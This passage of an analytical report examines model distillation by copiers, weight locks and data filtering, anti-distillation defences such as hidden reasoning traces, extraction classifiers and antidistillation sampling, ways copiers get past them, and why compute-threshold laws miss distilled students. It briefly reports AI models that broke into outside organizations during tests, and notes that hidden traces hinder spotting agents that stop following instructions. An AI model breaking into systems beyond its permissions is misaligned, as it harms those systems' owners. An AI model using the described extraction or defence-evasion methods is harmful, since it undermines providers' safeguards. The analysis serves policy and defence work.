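- They looked for the movable weights by their size. This identified them only partly, with an F1 score of about 54%, and did not show which parts to exchange.

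Invented biographies make a leak easy to detect because nobody can guess a fictional person's salary. That also makes them a poor model of a dangerous skill. Learning half of the biographies doesn't help with the other half, whereas the steps of a cyberattack are related to each other and to ordinary programming. A public version that writes good code might therefore recover much of the locked skill without the key, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering.

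The method also requires the developer to keep the private data separate. Both versions learn from the same public text in pretraining, so any hazardous material in that text reaches the public version too. The developer would have to filter the public text first, and the lock would protect only what the developer added afterwards. The experiments show that developers can add capabilities this way in small models, but not that they can find a dangerous ability that has emerged from general training and move it behind a key.

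The attacks tested were also limited. El Feghali and colleagues say they did not try some attacks, including searching for the right exchanges and analysing the model's internal activity, and they offer no proof of security. An attacker might, for instance, check guesses by measuring how well each arrangement predicts ordinary English text, because the correct one predicts it well. TaylorMLP's disguised weights also survived an attack by their designers, but the next team's attack succeeded.

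A simpler alternative is for the developer to put the private ability into a small set of extra weights and keep those secret. In the 180-million-weight model, a version with 1% more weights learned Spanish about as well as the rearranged version. El Feghali and colleagues prefer the key because all the weights stay public and the key is much smaller, at an estimated 266 kilobytes instead of 1.9 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. But 1.9 gigabytes is easy to send to an authorized laboratory. For a dangerous ability, keeping the extra weights private is safer because the public files then don't contain the ability. Either secret could leak, and a developer can't change the key for copies that people have already downloaded.

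### Could a stronger teacher restore what is missing?

Someone with the public weights could try to restore an ability by fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. None of the three research teams tested this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific text, Lee and colleagues on the kind of data they had removed, and El Feghali and colleagues on half of the biographies. Maier's account of Moonshot's filtering mentions no attempt to restore an ability.

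A model that resists learning a dangerous capability from scientific text may still learn it from a teacher model. In the chemistry experiment, open models learned far more from Claude's answers than from textbooks. A teacher's answers can explain each step, and whoever is training the student can ask about whatever it gets wrong. O'Brien and colleagues rely on good training text being scarce, and a teacher could also remove that shortage.

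However, those chemistry students were pretrained on unfiltered text. Claude's answers may have worked partly by making knowledge the students already had easier to use, and a model pretrained on filtered text has much less of that knowledge. It might need many more answers, or answers that state hazardous details outright, which a closed model's safeguards should block.

The closest existing evidence comes from a failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on the false versions would be harder to teach the truth. Instead, this training often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the models learned the subject's vocabulary and became better at guessing. A test of restoration would therefore need to measure more than multiple-choice scores, which could rise without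 the model gaining knowledge.

Restoring hacking skill looks easier, because a few hundred successful attempts produced most of the CTF-Dojo students' improvement. The obvious teacher for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a higher-scoring open model such as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which an attacker can run without a provider that might refuse requests. But the attacker could also use DeepSeek's model directly, so restoring Kimi's lost skill would be worth the effort mainly if the retrained Kimi outperformed its teacher, as some cybersecurity students have. Filtering by one developer therefore gives little protection while a comparable unfiltered model is freely available.

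The lock would probably make no difference to this kind of attack. In El Feghali's first test, the public version memorized 200 biographies about as quickly as an ordinary model. The key keeps people from extracting what the developer stored, but they can still teach the public version the same thing from another source. A student made by unlearning and distillation should behave much like a filtered model, since at best it relearns as slowly as one.

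Researchers could directly test how much filtering slows distillation, because O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. Training each on the same answers from a stronger model would show how many more answers the filtered one needs to reach a given score. If it needed only a few thousand more, filtering would delay a determined copier very little.

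## What can providers and lawmakers do about copying and partial release?

Most of a provider's defences against copying apply before it sends an answer. It can hide the most instructive part of the answer, block suspected copiers, or change its answers so that a student model learns less from them. Lawmakers can penalize copying or regulate the models it produces.

### Hiding the reasoning trace

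Companies usually show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full text. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic tested the effect of this by training students on traces from Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a student trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the problems, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The second student did clearly worse but was still a strong programmer. Without the base model's score, we can't tell how much either student learned from Claude.

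OpenAI reports a similar result for coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) states that students given the exact traces did better than students given summaries, even after some light reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* casts doubt on how long this advantage lasts. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on traces from a larger Qwen model. They then had one model summarize the traces and another, quite weak model expand the summaries into fuller reasoning, which they used to train a second student. The second student was worse at first. After reinforcement learning, both students performed about equally well on the two harder mathematics tests and beat a student that had learned nothing from the teacher. The researchers got similar results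 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

Both findings can be right. The mathematics students were small and their problems short, so reinforcement learning could fill in whatever the summaries left out. The missing detail may be harder to rediscover in a long programming task, and OpenAI's students had only light training after distillation. But any serious copier would use reinforcement learning, so a test that stops right after distillation probably overstates how much summaries protect a model.

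Summaries don't protect a model's hidden reasoning if users can get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes defences against this. Classifiers now check what the model sends to outside tools, and if a user edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that these figures are averages. They show that OpenAI has blocked the attacks it knows about, but they don't cover what a student can learn from the answers and summaries that every customer still receives.

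### What fell by 90 to 99%?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that, according to "early evidence", new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure covers only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

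To make its models harder to copy, Anthropic stops new API accounts from editing the conversation history of its latest models and stops older Claude models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits, and since late September they have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

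A fall in extracted tokens doesn't show that any student became weaker. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who had found a new method would be missing from the total. Copiers can still collect Claude's final answers and its actions in coding tasks, or have it grade another model's work. They can also move to another company's model, which Anthropic warns will happen unless other providers build similar defences.

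Losing data may also hurt a copier less than the size of the loss suggests, because early examples teach a student more than later ones. If Moonshot and MiniMax lost 90% of the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Interconnects estimated for their February campaigns, they would keep 15 to 40 billion, about as much as Olmo 3's worked examples. A 99% loss would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, a much more serious shortage for a frontier lab. The two ends of Anthropic's range could therefore affect a copier very differently, though the comparison is rough because Interconnects' estimates cover whole exchanges and Anthropic's reduction covers only reasoning.

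Anthropic could test whether the measures weakened students by training one student on what a distiller could collect before the measures and another on what it can collect now, then giving both the same reinforcement learning. The SWE-bench comparison is a step towards this, but it varies only the kind of trace, not the amount.

### Recognizing a copier

A provider can rarely tell the purpose of a single request. A request for each step of a proof may come from a researcher who wants to check it or a copier who wants to train a model on it. The Frontier Model Forum lists several common ways of collecting training data, such as asking a model to critique a chain of reasoning or explain how it graded an answer, and notes that all of them have harmless uses.

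Patterns across many requests are more telling. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, and unusually heavy traffic. It also asks providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because copiers spread their requests over many accounts and companies. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break* also favours examining requests in groups, but argues that current systems that do this mostly identify campaigns after the copiers have taken the data.

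Customer verification makes each false account more expensive to create. It works less well for resellers, because the provider knows who the reseller is but not who is sending the requests. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as harder to stop than direct collection. Checks on new accounts would not reveal that an honest customer later sold its transcripts.

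Even an accurate classifier can block more requests from honest users than from copiers. Anthropic's classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.1%, one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, and the classifier catches all of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 100 from copiers and about 1,000 from everyone else. Copiers may send a larger share of requests, given the size of the 2026 campaigns, but providers need to know that share to judge how many honest people a given error rate affects.

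Filters on a particular subject are easier to justify. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters reportedly stopped one lab from using the model to make its own model better at hacking. Such filters may be the most useful output-side defence against the spread of dangerous capability, because they withhold the answers that matter most without affecting the rest of the service. They are still incomplete, since the chemistry students improved at hazardous tasks after training on harmless answers.

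### Answers that teach less

A provider could also leave the trace visible but make it less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how words are sampled from the teacher. The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses its own small model, the proxy, as a stand-in.

The provider first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at, say, mathematics. It keeps two versions of the proxy, one normal and one with that change. For each possible next token i, it then calculates

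harm(i) = (log p(i, worsened proxy) − log p(i, normal proxy)) / ε

where ε is the size of the change. If the worsened proxy finds a token more likely than the normal one does, training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher therefore picks such tokens more often. At ordinary settings, its new probabilities are proportional to

p(i, teacher) × exp(λ × harm(i))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. For example, suppose the teacher would continue a solution with "so" half the time, "then" 30% of the time and "hence" 20%, and that λ × harm is 1 for "hence" and 0 for the others. The probability of "hence" rises to about 40%, and it becomes the likeliest word. A reader would hardly notice, but a student would train on thousands of such choices.

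Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the copier's student, so the defence had to work on a model family it hadn't been designed around. With the defence, the teacher could still get 70% of problems right, but training on its traces made the student worse. Making the teacher's word choices more random did the same harm to the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

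Seventy per cent is still a large sacrifice for a paid service. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the defence lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. They also found that the defence looked strong partly because the original test assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. The altered traces often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training made the student significantly better, without extra queries or any knowledge of the defence.

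Libon and colleagues want every such test to state how many queries the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and see. Without these details, a company or regulator could rely on a defence that works only against the weakest copiers.

Reinforcement learning undid the defence too. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break* tested the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the two less altered teachers did almost as well as a student of the unaltered one, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but mainly because the teacher's answers had become so bad. The tests covered only small models and mathematics, so a future version might last longer in other work. In its current form, the method harms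 honest customers more than a determined copier.

The US agencies suggest a more targeted approach, in which providers subtly alter their answers only for suspected copiers. Most customers would then lose nothing. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer who is refused an answer can see that and complain. Copiers may well notice the altered answers, since the same advisory describes them checking the quality of what they collect.

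### Who else pays

Hiding reasoning traces makes it harder to supervise an AI agent. O'Shei argues that users pay for these tokens and need them, because the trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out the step that would have alarmed someone. But summaries can help both users and providers by keeping passwords and other secrets in the reasoning from leaking.

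The work of auditors and researchers looks like copying. A safety evaluation may send thousands of similar, difficult prompts from a new account in a few hours. If the provider secretly alters its answers to that account, the evaluation won't reflect the answers ordinary customers get. Restrictions on log-probabilities have already removed one of the evaluators' better tools. Providers could exempt approved evaluators, but unless a regulator or another outside body kept the list, the company under examination would decide who may examine it properly.

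Measures meant to deceive copiers can also affect ordinary customers. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code showed that the API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions to defend against distillation.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. As the company points out, distillers are paying customers, so doing nothing is more profitable in the short run. This is a reason to doubt that every provider will adopt voluntary measures.

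### Why training compute misses a student

Several laws decide which models need special care by the amount of computation used in training. A standard estimate is

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

because each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to work out how the weights should change. Training a student with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens of a teacher's answers therefore takes

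6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, roughly 2.4 million and 24 million times as many as this training run needs. A modern graphics processor could do the run in about three hours, though in practice the job would be spread over several. Longer training would also fall far below the thresholds. If each of the 800,000 samples used for R1's students had 10,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-weight student would have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

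The result depends on whose computation counts under the law. The table assumes a teacher with a trillion weights and a student built on a base model like Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Work counted | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the answers | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pretraining the student's base model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
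| Training a frontier teacher | over 10²⁶ |

Even the first three together stay below 10²⁵. Much of this student's ability may come from the teacher's training, but only a rule that counts that training would cover the student. Thresholds are less likely to miss a company that pretrains its own very large model and later trains it on a competitor's answers, since the pretraining alone may exceed the limit.

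### How existing rules treat students and parts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's recitals count synthetic data generation towards that total, but this adds almost nothing in the example. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the base model in the table, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about 500,000 times what the distillation took.

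The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, benchmark results and number of users. A small but dangerous student could therefore fall under the stricter duties, but only after the Commission had noticed it and acted, which may be too late if anyone can download the weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, so nobody can avoid the law by splitting training into stages. But the law doesn't count the teacher's compute toward the student's total, so the student in the table reaches only about 6% of the threshold.

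New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Its definition of a frontier model included any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, whose definition has no such clause.

The June text would have missed many students anyway. Three hours of training on a graphics processor costs a few dollars, far below the text's $5 million limit. The text also defined distillation as training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which leaves out a student as large as its teacher. The cost limit had a sensible purpose, since without it a university group that fine-tuned a small model on a few chatbot answers could have had a frontier developer's duties. But cost is a poor way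 to tell that group from someone copying dangerous capabilities, because a dangerous specialist model can be just as cheap to train.

None of these laws was written with partial releases in mind. An embedding matrix can't perform tasks, so it seems very unlikely to count as a general-purpose model under the EU Act. The status of a nearly complete set of layers is less clear, because the recipient might rebuild the missing ones. A developer that publishes only some layers can't rely on the Act's open-source exemption, which requires it to make the model's weights public.

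SB 53 is more helpful on theft. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and it defines a weight as a single numerical parameter, so it would plausibly cover a stolen layer or an output matrix worked out from an API. It would not cover distillation, because the copier takes no weights.

US export controls have a similar gap. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Export law also generally doesn't cover published information, so the government has little power under it to control an embedding matrix or student model that a developer has put online.

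### Proposals aimed at distillation

The US government could instead add particular companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the government had not listed any company over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now Z.AI and one of the accused companies, in January 2025 for other reasons. Z.AI still went on to release GLM-5.2, which was only months behind the leading US models.

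A bipartisan bill in Congress from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance could help smaller providers that can't afford research like Anthropic's, but it wouldn't by itself deter copiers. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalising illicit extraction, sharing threat information and building American open models that could compete with Chinese ones on price.

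The last of these addresses a different problem from the other two. The report found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Punishing distillation might slow the development of those models, but it wouldn't give the businesses an alternative.

### Is distillation a threat, or ordinary competition?

Anthropic, the US agencies and the House committee are among those who treat unauthorized distillation as a security threat. They argue that it lets a company approach the frontier quickly, and that the company then releases the ability without comparable safeguards. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a House bill, H.R. 8283, and Entity List sanctions, arguing that they would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. Hansen begins with American models that broke into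 outside organizations during tests. Those incidents show why developers might need the time, but they would have happened without distillation, and a longer lead helps only if developers use it for safety.

The argument for sanctions depends on how much dangerous ability copying transfers. If Chinese labs would have reached the same point a few months later through their own research, sanctions would delay them by only those few months. The delay could still be valuable if American companies used it to fix the software flaws that new models can exploit. The claim about safeguards is a weaker reason to act against distillation in particular, since any open model can lose its refusals, distilled or not.

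Others see distillation as a normal part of research and competition. Anthropic itself calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" when a company does it with permission. Researchers use it to make models small enough to run on a phone or in a hospital, and to study risks, as in the hazardous chemistry experiment. Ownership is also unclear. American copyright law protects only work with a human author, and AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

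This is a good argument against a broad ban, which could criminalise students and start-ups for breaking a company's terms of use, but a weak defence of using false accounts or sending customers' conversations to a competitor without telling them. A law could punish those acts as fraud or breaches of privacy without deciding whether learning from a model's answers is theft. Diplomatic risk is another reason to keep the law narrow, since China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

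### Judging a model by what it can do

A third approach regulates a model's release according to tests, regardless of where its ability came from. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose one version, which ties a model's level of openness to the safety its developer has shown. The argument for this approach is that a student able to help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether it learned from Claude, from a textbook or from its own attempts. Tests would also catch the 70-billion-weight student that every compute threshold misses, without restricting a harmless copy of a search model.

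Testing a model is slower and less certain than counting the operations used to train it. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can't test the model until it exists. Evaluators may also miss an ability that a determined user would find. Before testing an open model, they should therefore fine-tune it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and remove its refusals. This is expensive, and requiring it for every small student would burden many harmless projects. Full testing could be reserved for students that are flagged by a quick first test or known to have learned from a frontier teacher.

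One country's tests cannot stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights. AISI and CAISI could measure Kimi K3's cyber ability, but they had no power to prevent its release. Companies can still use the results to decide which attacks to prepare for, and a government can refuse to buy a model that tests badly.

For a partial release, the test should cover what a recipient could build from the released parts. Llama2-70B is useless without its last two layers, but Huang and colleagues restored much of its ability with modest training. Before such a release, the developer should have a team try to rebuild the model, starting from the closest public base model and using a realistic amount of training, and then test the result for dangerous capability. A release of only the embedding matrix would not need this test.
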